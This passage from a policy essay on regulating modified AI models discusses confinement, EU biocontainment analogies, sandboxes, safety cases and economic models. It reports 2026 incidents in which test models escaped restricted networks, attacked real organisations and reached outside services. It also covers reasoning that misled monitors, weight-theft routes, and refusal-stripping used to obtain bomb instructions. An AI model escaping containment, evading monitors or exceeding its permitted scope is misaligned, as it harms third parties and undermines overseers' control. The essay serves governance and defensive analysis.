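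The firm should also be careful about assuming that its barriers fail independently. If they do, three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would all fail together only once in a million attempts. But a single mistake can defeat several barriers, for instance if one administrator's account controls the network, the logs and the alarm. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

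### Outsiders, thieves and insiders

Confinement works best against misuse by outsiders. A criminal who can't send the firm's model a request gains nothing from its weakened refusals.

This protects only what the firm has added, though. The original model is open-weight, so anyone with suitable data could repeat the fine-tuning on a hundred rented chips in under two hours. The firm therefore has to guard its training data as carefully as its weights, especially the data from its own audits. The 100 million tokens of training data are about 400 megabytes of text, at roughly four characters per token, and fit on a memory stick.

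The weights are much bulkier, which helps against theft over a network. They take up 800 gigabytes, and the time needed to copy them is:

time = size / speed

A thief copying the weights at one gigabit per second would need less than two hours. If the firm lets only 100 megabytes a day leave its network, which is plenty for written reports, the same theft would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to five and a half years. A cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures against both routes. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

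Insiders are a harder problem because the firm has to give them access to the model. An analyst could pass off a rival's software as a client's and ask the model to find flaws in it. Confinement makes this slower and leaves a record. Requiring a colleague to approve each new piece of software would make it harder still, but two analysts working together could get around that.

Confinement also prevents only some accidents. If the model deletes files on an isolated test machine, the firm loses an afternoon's work, whereas the same mistake on a client's live system could stop payments. But confinement doesn't prevent harm that happens within the permitted use. A hospital could restrict a medical model to its own doctors and network, and patients would still suffer if the model recommended the wrong dose and a doctor followed its advice. The hospital has to show by other means that the model's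 answers are safe enough.

A developer who publishes a modified model's weights can no longer confine the model to a restricted environment. Theft of the weights has the same effect, except that fewer people have a copy at first.

### Contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms

The EU has regulated a similar arrangement in biology since 1990. Its rules cover the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009).

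The user first assesses the risk. The assessment covers the original organism, the inserted genetic material, the vector that carries it, the resulting organism and the planned activity. For a modified AI model, the counterparts would be the original model, the training data, the training method, the modified model and its intended use. The assessment puts the activity into one of four classes. In case of doubt, the user has to apply the stricter protective measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for less. The class also determines how long the user has to wait:

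| Class | Risk | What the user does before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notifies the authority when first using the premises, then only keeps records |
| 2 | Low | Notifies the authority, then starts at once if the premises already qualify for class 2 or above, or otherwise after 45 days without an objection |
| 3 | Moderate | Waits for written consent, which takes up to 45 days for premises that already qualify and up to 90 for others |
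| 4 | High | Waits for consent as in class 3 |

The physical measures become stricter with each class. A class 2 laboratory must restrict access. A class 3 laboratory must normally also be separate from other areas and filter its exhaust air. A class 4 laboratory has an airlock entrance and treats even the water from its showers.

An AI regulator could likewise base the waiting period on the danger. A company that confines a slightly altered customer-service model could start work once it had notified the regulator, while the security firm would probably have to wait for consent. The regulator would first need a way to assign risk classes, and it has far less experience with AI models than biologists have with bacteria.

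Some other parts of the directive would transfer more easily. Users must test and maintain their barriers and, when necessary, test for live organisms outside the main barrier. The security firm could similarly search its other computers for files whose hashes match those of its weights. If a failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must be an emergency plan before work starts, and organisations that an accident could affect must be told about the plan without having to ask. For the security firm, those organisations would include its clients.

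The user can't keep the class of work, the containment measures or the foreseeable effects confidential. An AI regulator might publish only a summary of the measures, because full details of a computer network could help someone break into it.

Even strict biological containment can fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England and infected livestock on eight farms. The site handled the virus at the highest level of containment, under separate rules for animal diseases. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from old drains and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. An inspection of the laboratories alone would have missed the problem. The organisations involved had discussed replacing the pipes for years without finding the money.

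AI models are harder to contain than bacteria in two ways. Disinfectant kills a spilled culture, but a leaked copy of a model's weights will work as well in ten years as it does today. Some AI models also now look for ways out of their restricted environment, which bacteria don't do.

### Regulatory sandboxes and vetted access

Engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment, but an AI regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026.

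Under the Act, the authority can suspend testing in a sandbox if it finds a significant risk that the company can't adequately reduce. When testing ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the law. The company remains liable for harm to others, but it doesn't face administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Spain ran an early pilot with 12 systems and later published guides for other companies. There is little evidence yet on whether sandboxes make systems safer.

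A regulatory sandbox doesn't necessarily confine a model, since its plan may allow tests with real customers over the open internet. It would also be a poor permanent arrangement for the security firm, which wants to use its model for years. But it could help at the start, when the firm and the authority have to agree on which tests would show that the closed network is good enough.

In a vetted-access programme, the original developer chooses who may use a dangerous model. In the best-known example, Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, citing its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, so the restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. A review by the research organisation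 Epoch AI found a real improvement in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure how much it helped with finding them. The review covers the model's abilities and provides little evidence on whether the vetting kept it from people who would misuse it.

The developer in such a programme keeps the weights but doesn't control its customers' computers. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still developing practices for partners who already had access to Claude Mythos 5, a later model that runs without its usual cyber safeguards. Vetting also depends on knowing a customer's history. Williams and colleagues suggest refusing access to developers who have previously breached their duties, which they note would require some kind of central register.

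### Test environments that failed in 2026

The best evidence on how confinement fails comes from AI companies' tests of their own models. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. In the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in most detail, the models ran without some or all of their usual safeguards because the companies wanted to measure the models' full hacking skill. The test environment therefore had to prevent the harm, as the security firm's network would have to.

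Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told the models it was testing that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that built the tests, had left the connection on, and neither company noticed. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets but attacked three real organisations instead. In the worst intrusion, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, code that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks.

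The initial review covered 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a firm that watched 300 trial jobs would have about a 99% chance of seeing no intrusions. The rate would differ elsewhere because these incidents came from errors in particular tests, but an absence of incidents is still poor evidence that a network is closed. To check, somebody has to try to open an outside connection from inside the network. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

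Anthropic's review was also incomplete. In September, it reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records the original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The security firm would have far fewer records, but it would still need a full list of everywhere its model runs before it could claim to have checked everything.

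Other companies had similar trouble with contractors. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on US Rep. Lieu's website. OpenAI has disclosed two third-party tests in which its models unexpectedly reached the internet, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. If the security firm rents its closed network from a hosting company, it has to state in its safety case which of the two companies checks each connection.

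The models that breached Hugging Face had to break through OpenAI's barriers, and OpenAI missed an early warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw a model using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May sighting was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the models were online again. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led OpenAI to the cause. The security firm should repeat its escape tests after every repair, because repairs change the environment. It should also report every unexplained connection to the person responsible for the safety case, even if the connection looks trivial.

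Many of the tasks in OpenAI's tests may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. Some models tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution. The security firm can't ensure this for its own tasks, because well-written software may contain no flaw for the model to find. The firm therefore has to train and instruct its model to treat "nothing found" as an acceptable result, and has to test whether the model stops when there is nothing left to try.

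### Monitoring, stopping and reporting

A developer can't count on the model to behave well after a barrier fails. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models' written reasoning treated the real targets as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased and the models had been reckless. In a replica of such a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The replica really was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

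The same bias can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A new monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. The firm could add a simple rule that blocks any attempt to connect to an outside address, whatever the model's reasons.

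Detection is useful only if someone then stops the model. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a job within 35 seconds without relying on the job to respond to a stop command. A small firm could install a switch that cuts the power and adopt a written rule that any analyst may use it without asking.

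Companies have also been slow to tell the victims. OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and the company found out in mid-August. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the authorities in September, using a general email address. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that it should have handled its response better. Under the EU's biological rules, a user must inform the authority of an accident immediately and describe the circumstances, what escaped, the likely effects and the measures taken. The authorities also keep a register of accidents and their causes so that other laboratories can learn from them. With a similar register for AI, other companies might have learned of Anthropic's contractor problem without each having to search its own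 records first.

Anthropic says its test environments had relied largely on a single layer of defence, namely the way they were configured. Its new practices for outside testers amount to a reasonable checklist for the security firm:

- Allow no internet access by default, and confirm this before every test.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment.
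- Write the boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains useful if somebody has left a connection on, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the exercise if it goes beyond its permitted scope.

The first of these measures cannot be used in tests that need internet access. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection, and the model took unauthorised actions online. If the security firm wanted to let its model search the web, it would have to replace its argument about connections with one about how the model would behave, which would be much harder to support.

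OpenAI similarly says companies should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings as well, and it trains them without live internet access. OpenAI says raising the standard of its environments has caused great cost and delay. It had to check each type of work separately before that work could resume. The security firm has only one type of work and doesn't need outside connections, so its costs should be much lower, but it may have only one or two people who could do the checking.

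### Confinement under the EU AI Act

Confinement doesn't exempt a developer from the EU's rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can't use existing safeguards to argue against classifying its model as one with systemic risk, and this applies to a closed network too. The network can help meet the provider's duty to reduce systemic risk, but the provider must still keep assessing that risk. This makes sense because the network could fail or the provider could open it, and the authority would then want to know that the model existed.

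Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the rules either. The duties apply to providers who place a model on the market, which the Commission takes to include internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own modified model to decide who gets a loan would presumably be covered.

The security firm did too little fine-tuning to become a provider. If it had used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, its audits for clients would probably count as placing the model on the market, as long as the model was essential to them. Its early experiments probably would not count, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The firm's legal position could therefore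 change when an analyst first used the model on a client's software, even if the network stayed the same.

### Inspection, change of use and exit

An authority that accepts confinement as a mitigation needs to be able to check it at short notice. An inspector could choose a machine on the closed network and try to reach an outside address from it. The inspector could also compare the analysts' accounts with the current staff list, compute the hashes of the weights, look for copies in the backups, and trigger a practice alarm to time how long the firm takes to stop the model. The authority would need the same rights at any contractor that runs part of the environment.

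The EU's biological rules let the authority set conditions on the work, limit how long it may continue, and suspend it if new information changes the risk. A user who learns something important or makes a significant change must inform the authority as soon as possible. AI developers should normally give notice before making such a change, because a model can do damage within minutes of getting a new connection.

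The firm would need consent before adding an outside connection, a tool that acts on real systems, a new group of users or a new site. It could replace a departing analyst without consent. Improvements to the model should also require consent, even if the network doesn't change. For example, the authority might approve the network for models that solve up to 60% of the hacking problems. A version that solved 65% would then need new escape tests before the analysts could use it.

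Taking a modified model out of confinement should require a new safety argument. When modified micro-organisms leave containment, the directive no longer covers them, and separate EU laws on releasing or selling them may apply. Similarly, if the security firm wanted to sell its model, it would have to show that the model was safe without the closed network. The firm would need the authority's consent before publishing the weights, because publication can't be undone.

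The reason for confinement may also disappear. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable of hacking as its own. If anyone could download a model that solved 55% of the hacking problems, confining the firm's version would achieve very little, and the firm could reasonably ask the authority to relax the conditions. The authority should still ask why the other model was considered safe to publish, because otherwise a bad release could be used to justify another.

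A firm that retires its model should delete the weights, the backups and the training data. An inspector can check the disks on the firm's list, but nobody can prove that an employee didn't keep another copy. Insolvency is a particular danger because the weights may be among the firm's most valuable assets, and its creditors will want to sell them. The conditions should require any buyer to set up an equivalent environment before receiving the weights, and whoever winds up the firm to notify the authority before the sale.

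## Whether the duties are worth imposing

The case for registration and safety-case duties needs five premises:

1. Some modifications raise a model's risk to an unacceptable level.
2. Original developers can't prevent all of these modifications.
3. The developer who modifies a model can detect the added risk and reduce it.
4. A regulator can find and punish developers who don't.
5. The benefits are greater than the costs.

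A premise can be true of one kind of developer but not another. A company that sells a modified model to hospitals, unlike an anonymous hobbyist, is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

### Whether any modification is dangerous enough

Experiments have shown that cheap fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and improve its narrow skills. Modifications can therefore raise risk, but these experiments don't establish that the added risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are good evidence for scepticism about the duties, because even a well-funded attempt to make the model dangerous didn't get it to the "High" threshold.

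Cases of actual harm don't settle the question either. Williams and colleagues point out that modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, have made deepfakes more realistic. Journalists have reported on deepfakes used for pornography and disinformation, but nobody knows how many of those deepfakes were made with modified models.

The gpt-oss result applies to one model from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. The argument also changes once an original model is capable of serious harm and only its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A modifier can then make the risk unacceptable by removing the refusals, without adding any capabilities. The premise is therefore false for most of the models on Hugging Face but becomes more plausible as original models improve. This supports limiting the duties to people who modify models that are already regulated.

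### What original developers can't prevent

An original developer has some control over fine-tuning while it keeps the weights private, but very little once they are public. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, gives two early examples. Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and other people soon published a version without the safety features, called "Llama 2 Uncensored". One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes, asked how to make a bomb from household materials, and got a compelling if not fully coherent answer. In the second example, someone trained an open model to write hate speech in the style of the internet forum 4chan. Hugging Face eventually removed the model, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

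Governments could instead regulate original developers' decision to publish their weights. Harris wanted to pause open releases until removing a model's safety features would take bad actors nearly as much effort as training a similar model. No known safeguard meets that standard, so the pause would amount to a ban on capable open-weight models for now. A government unwilling to go that far has to accept that original developers will not prevent every dangerous modification.

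### Whether the modifier can do anything about it

Downstream developers know their training data, tools and customers better than anyone else. They can run a refusal test before and after fine-tuning, and some repairs take only seconds. But many have never written a safety argument, few experts are available to help, and developers who fine-tune through an API have limited access to the model.

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the original developer supplied its limits and tests and an independent assessor ran the confidential tests. Without that help, a downstream developer could still keep the model on a closed network or decide not to use it. The second option takes no expertise, but if it is the only way a small developer can comply, the duty effectively bans its work. The fairness of the safety-case duty therefore depends heavily on what the original developer must share.

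### Finding and punishing the others

Criminals will ignore both duties, so most of the benefit would have to come from developers who are honest, careless or open to deterrence. A developer who cares only about money complies if:

cost of complying < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose that a safety case costs $60,000 and that 5% of developers who skip it get caught. To deter skipping, the penalty then has to exceed $1.2 million. Existing AI laws allow fines on this scale. The EU AI Act's fines go up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. But a hobbyist with $5,000 in the bank can't pay $1.2 million, so a larger fine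 would make no difference. To deter hobbyists like this, the regulator has to raise the chance of being caught, for example by having model hubs check registration numbers.

The duties are harder to enforce against developers abroad. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A European regulator could stop a company from selling a modified Kimi K3 in Europe, but it couldn't stop someone in a third country from uploading one. Harris would forbid anyone to distribute unregistered models above a certain threshold, but this probably wouldn't stop distribution through file-sharing networks.

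The regulator also needs enough staff. The American nuclear regulator had nearly 3,000 employees in 2024 and oversaw fewer than 100 power reactors, along with medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. In the same year, the European Commission announced that its new AI Office would employ more than 140 people, and modified models are a small part of their work.

By a rough calculation, safety cases could quickly overwhelm an office of that size. Hugging Face gains about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, or 73,000 a year. If the duties covered 1% of them and each safety case took a reviewer three weeks, the authority would need almost 50 reviewers for that model family alone. If the duties covered 10%, it would need almost 500. Reading only one case in ten would cut both figures by 90%, but reviewers would miss most of the mistakes.

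*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments will be short of technical competence and attention for AI even if they have the budget, so they should avoid spreading their experts thinly. This is a good reason to impose the duties on very few developers at first.

### Costs, small developers and paperwork

Nobody appears to have estimated what these two duties would cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that complying with the whole AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures are upper estimates and cover a much longer list of duties.

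Predictions about the effects of such duties can be compared with what happened after the EU introduced its data protection law, the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits. Firms also stored 26% less data, but this raised their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data was a small part of those costs. The burden fell mainly on small firms, and large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated. The review therefore favours reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. This approach is harder to justify for modified models, because a small firm can make a very dangerous one.

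Small developers would suffer most. For the security firm, registration might take a day, but suppose its safety case costs $60,000 in staff time and outside tests. Its fine-tuning needed about 170 hours on one chip, or about $700 at $4 an hour, so the safety case would cost nearly 90 times as much as the computing. If the whole project cost $600,000, including data and salaries, the safety case would add 10%. For a university lab with a budget of $20,000, the same safety case would cost three times the budget.

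An exemption for research in a restricted environment would help some academics, but it would not cover the many who publish their weights so that others can check their results. A public testing service could run the standard tests on academic models for free. That would move the cost to taxpayers, who also benefit from the research.

The number of developers covered matters even more than the cost for each one. If 1,000 developers a year each spend $60,000, the total is $60 million. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, counted damage of more than $500 million as a critical harm. Preventing one $500 million disaster about every eight years would cover the developers' spending, leaving aside the cost of the regulator and the value of useful models that the duties deter people from building. With 50,000 developers the total would be $3 billion, and the duties would have to prevent six such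 disasters every year. Nobody can say how many disasters a narrow duty would prevent, but it could plausibly be worth its cost, while a duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model almost certainly would not be.

A safety case could also do harm if it reassures people without testing anything. Customers might trust a model more because its developer had filed a 200-page document, even if all the scores in it came from a broken test. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns of "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Avoision is attractive under the AI Act because high compliance costs tempt firms to get around the law, while heavy fines discourage them from openly breaking it. Under the safety-case duty, a developer might do the same by choosing an easy test or hiring a friendly assessor.

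The best protection is for the authority to repeat a few tests itself on the registered weights, without warning. An authority that can't afford this might do better to require only registration from most developers. Registration costs little, but it is not evidence that a model is safe.

### What the alternatives would achieve

Governments could deal with modified models in at least five other ways:

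| Alternative | When it takes effect | Can a regulator act against the modifier? | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on original developers only | Mainly before release | No | A few large companies |
| Liability | After harm | No, but victims can sue | Developers who cause provable harm |
| Voluntary guidance | Before or after release | No | Those who choose to follow it |
| Rules on uses | Before or during a covered use | Only if the modifier is also a covered user or supplier | Businesses that use AI |
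| Rules on companies | Continuously | Only if the modifier is very large | The biggest developers |

#### Duties on original developers only

Supporters of this option can point out that original developers have the money and expertise, and that many already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and allow for later modifications in their capability tests. A law would make the rest do the same. Williams and colleagues think some duties of this kind will be necessary in any case, but that these duties alone would leave a loophole. A company barred from training its own models on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune them on that data. Close monitoring could also require original developers to store customers' conversations for long periods.

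Open-source advocates have a broader objection. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) imagines a law that makes artists liable for any offence caused by other people's adaptations of their work, and another that makes a carmaker responsible when a suicide bomber uses one of its cars. Under such laws, few artists would publish anything, and the carmaker would have to control every car after selling it. AI developers build on open-source components and release their own work expecting others to adapt it. Howell argues that if they had to answer for all the consequences, they could work only in closed communities.

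Howell's argument is persuasive against unlimited liability, but weaker against a duty to test foreseeable modifications before release. Even manufacturers of ordinary products have some responsibility for misuse. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 judgment from Ohio in which the court said failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Howell's argument also makes the modifier the obvious person to hold responsible for a harmful modification, although Howell doesn't propose duties on modifiers.

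Harris generally supports open-source software but would not exempt open models. Developers would have to register models above certain thresholds and would be liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Any model that cost more than $100,000 to train or has more than 10 billion parameters would fall in the higher-risk group, which would now include a great many models. Harris agrees that no single company should control access to AI, and would allow open releases if developers can show that nobody can repurpose the model to cause harm.

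#### Liability after harm

Liability has the advantage that legislators don't have to predict what will go wrong, because developers pay only for harm that happens. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software explicitly, and member states have until December 2026 to adopt it into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

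Under one proposal, the directive and the AI Act would use the same definition of a substantial modification. A modification would normally qualify if it used more than a third as much computation as the original training, or if a structured review of its likely consequences found a major increase in risk. Whoever made the modification would become both the model's provider and its manufacturer.

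The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data, so it excludes discrimination and damage to reputation. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that might have covered some of the other harms. If the security firm's model escaped and disrupted a bank, the bank probably couldn't claim under the directive, because the firm never put the model on the market and the bank's losses aren't consumer losses. The bank would have to rely on its contract or on national tort law, the general law on compensation for harm.

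Victims would also have to find out that a modified model was involved and, in many cases, prove that its developer was careless. Even if they were certain to win, they could collect little from a small developer. A firm with $2 million in assets can't lose much more from a $500 million disaster than from a $2 million one, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

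#### Voluntary guidance

A government can issue guidance without passing a law and can easily correct mistakes in it. Williams and colleagues suggest that guidance could advise downstream developers to choose original models that come with proper documentation and a way to report incidents. It could also advise developers who suspect that they have increased a model's risk to assess that risk and release the model only if they can reduce it to an acceptable level. Small developers could use the guidance to press original developers for information, and courts might consult it when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

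Guidance would help mainly with honest mistakes, which probably account for a large share of weakened safeguards. It would give a regulator no power over developers who ignore it. It is still a sensible first step, because the regulator would learn which tests developers can manage before making any compulsory.

#### Rules on uses

People who favour regulating uses of AI argue that original developers should be free to experiment and that the law should focus on settings where AI can hurt someone, such as hospitals and banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such rules can be more burdensome than rules on models, because far more people use AI than build it. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions about, for example, jobs and loans. On a literal reading, a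 business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

Rules on how models are used work well for a hospital that deploys a medical fine-tune, because the hospital knows what the answers are for. They do little about a developer who removes a model's refusals and publishes it without ever using it. Users may also be unable to detect faults that arose during training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

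#### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest AI developers as organisations. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that thresholds for individual models go out of date too quickly. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used less training computation than SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company's spending is easier to track, and regulators could also examine its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI.

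They also warn that if a model's dangerous properties trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. The proposed duties share this weakness.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would spare start-ups and make good use of scarce experts, but it would exempt the security firm, which spends far less than $1 billion, however dangerous the firm's model became. They accept that other kinds of rules may also have a role. Rules based on a company's spending could therefore cover the original developers, with a narrow duty for anyone who modifies those developers' most dangerous models.

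### When a rule on one developer makes the product less safe

All these comparisons assume that a rule on one company doesn't change how the others behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine what happens if it does.

Their model has an original developer and a downstream developer. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The developers agree how to divide their future revenue. The original developer then brings the technology to some level of safety, and the downstream developer can raise it further. If either developer walks away, both earn nothing.

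In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they invest in, and revenue equals the safety of the finished product. Let s₀ be the level of safety the original developer reaches, s₁ the level of the finished product, and δ the original developer's share of revenue:

original developer's profit = δ × s₁ − s₀²

downstream developer's profit = (1 − δ) × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the previous one. If the two divide revenue equally, the formulas give these results, in arbitrary units:

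| Minimum safety | Original developer adds | Downstream developer adds | Final safety | Original developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the finished product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the original model and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

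Without a rule, the downstream developer adds 0.25 to the safety level of whatever it receives. If the original developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and both would lose revenue. If a rule requires the finished product to reach at least 0.49, the downstream developer has to meet that level whatever it receives. The original developer then stops investing in safety, which saves it 0.0625 and costs it only 0.005 in revenue. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

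With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A stricter minimum can't reduce safety, because it exceeds what the companies would have provided without the law. But it may leave the downstream developer with no profit, as in the third row.

Minimums on both companies double the product's safety and increase both companies' earnings. The companies couldn't achieve this by agreement alone. If each promised to add 0.50 and the original developer went first, the downstream developer would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the original developer would be worse off than with no agreement. Regulation removes the incentive to break the promise, so Laufer and colleagues describe it as a commitment device.

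They prove that whenever a fixed division of revenue gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the downstream developer backfires. In 49,686 simulated games that also included investment in performance, they again found backfiring when the minimum for the finished product was slightly below the unregulated level. Both companies gained most reliably when the regulator placed roughly equal demands on them. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show which legal instrument to use.

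### Which assumptions matter

A rival economic model doesn't produce the backfiring effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one original developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. Safety accidents cost those companies money, and both sides can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data. Under these assumptions, a minimum safety requirement on either side never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the original developer out of the market or make its customers stop using the AI model.

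Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the cost formula used by Laufer and colleagues and to their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition. How downstream developers respond also seems crucial to the difference. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated downstream developer adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so the final product is less safe when the original developer does less. In Tsoy's model, an unregulated downstream developer raises safety to a fixed target, so it already makes up for an original developer that does too little, and a minimum below that target has no effect. Data on how companies respond could show which model is closer to reality, but neither paper has any.

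Both models also assume that everyone obeys the law and that safer products earn more money or cost less to operate. These assumptions are reasonable for a hospital's supplier, but not for someone who attracts users by removing a model's refusals. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

The most important limitation for the proposed duties is that downstream developers in both models can only make a product safer, whereas the duties exist because some real developers make it more dangerous. If the law required only that a modified AI model be no less safe than the original, every downstream developer in both models would comply without doing anything. The results therefore do not show how well such a rule would work against people who strip safeguards. They also have little bearing on registration, which sets no minimum level of safety.

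The backfiring result is more relevant where a developer has to show in a safety case that the finished model stays below a fixed risk limit. An original developer might then skip its own worst-case fine-tuning tests, reasoning that anyone who modifies the model will have to test it anyway. The proposal partly guards against this by covering only modifications of models whose original developers are already regulated. To close the gap, the regulator would also have to require those tests from original developers and not let them count downstream developers' testing as a safeguard in their safety cases.
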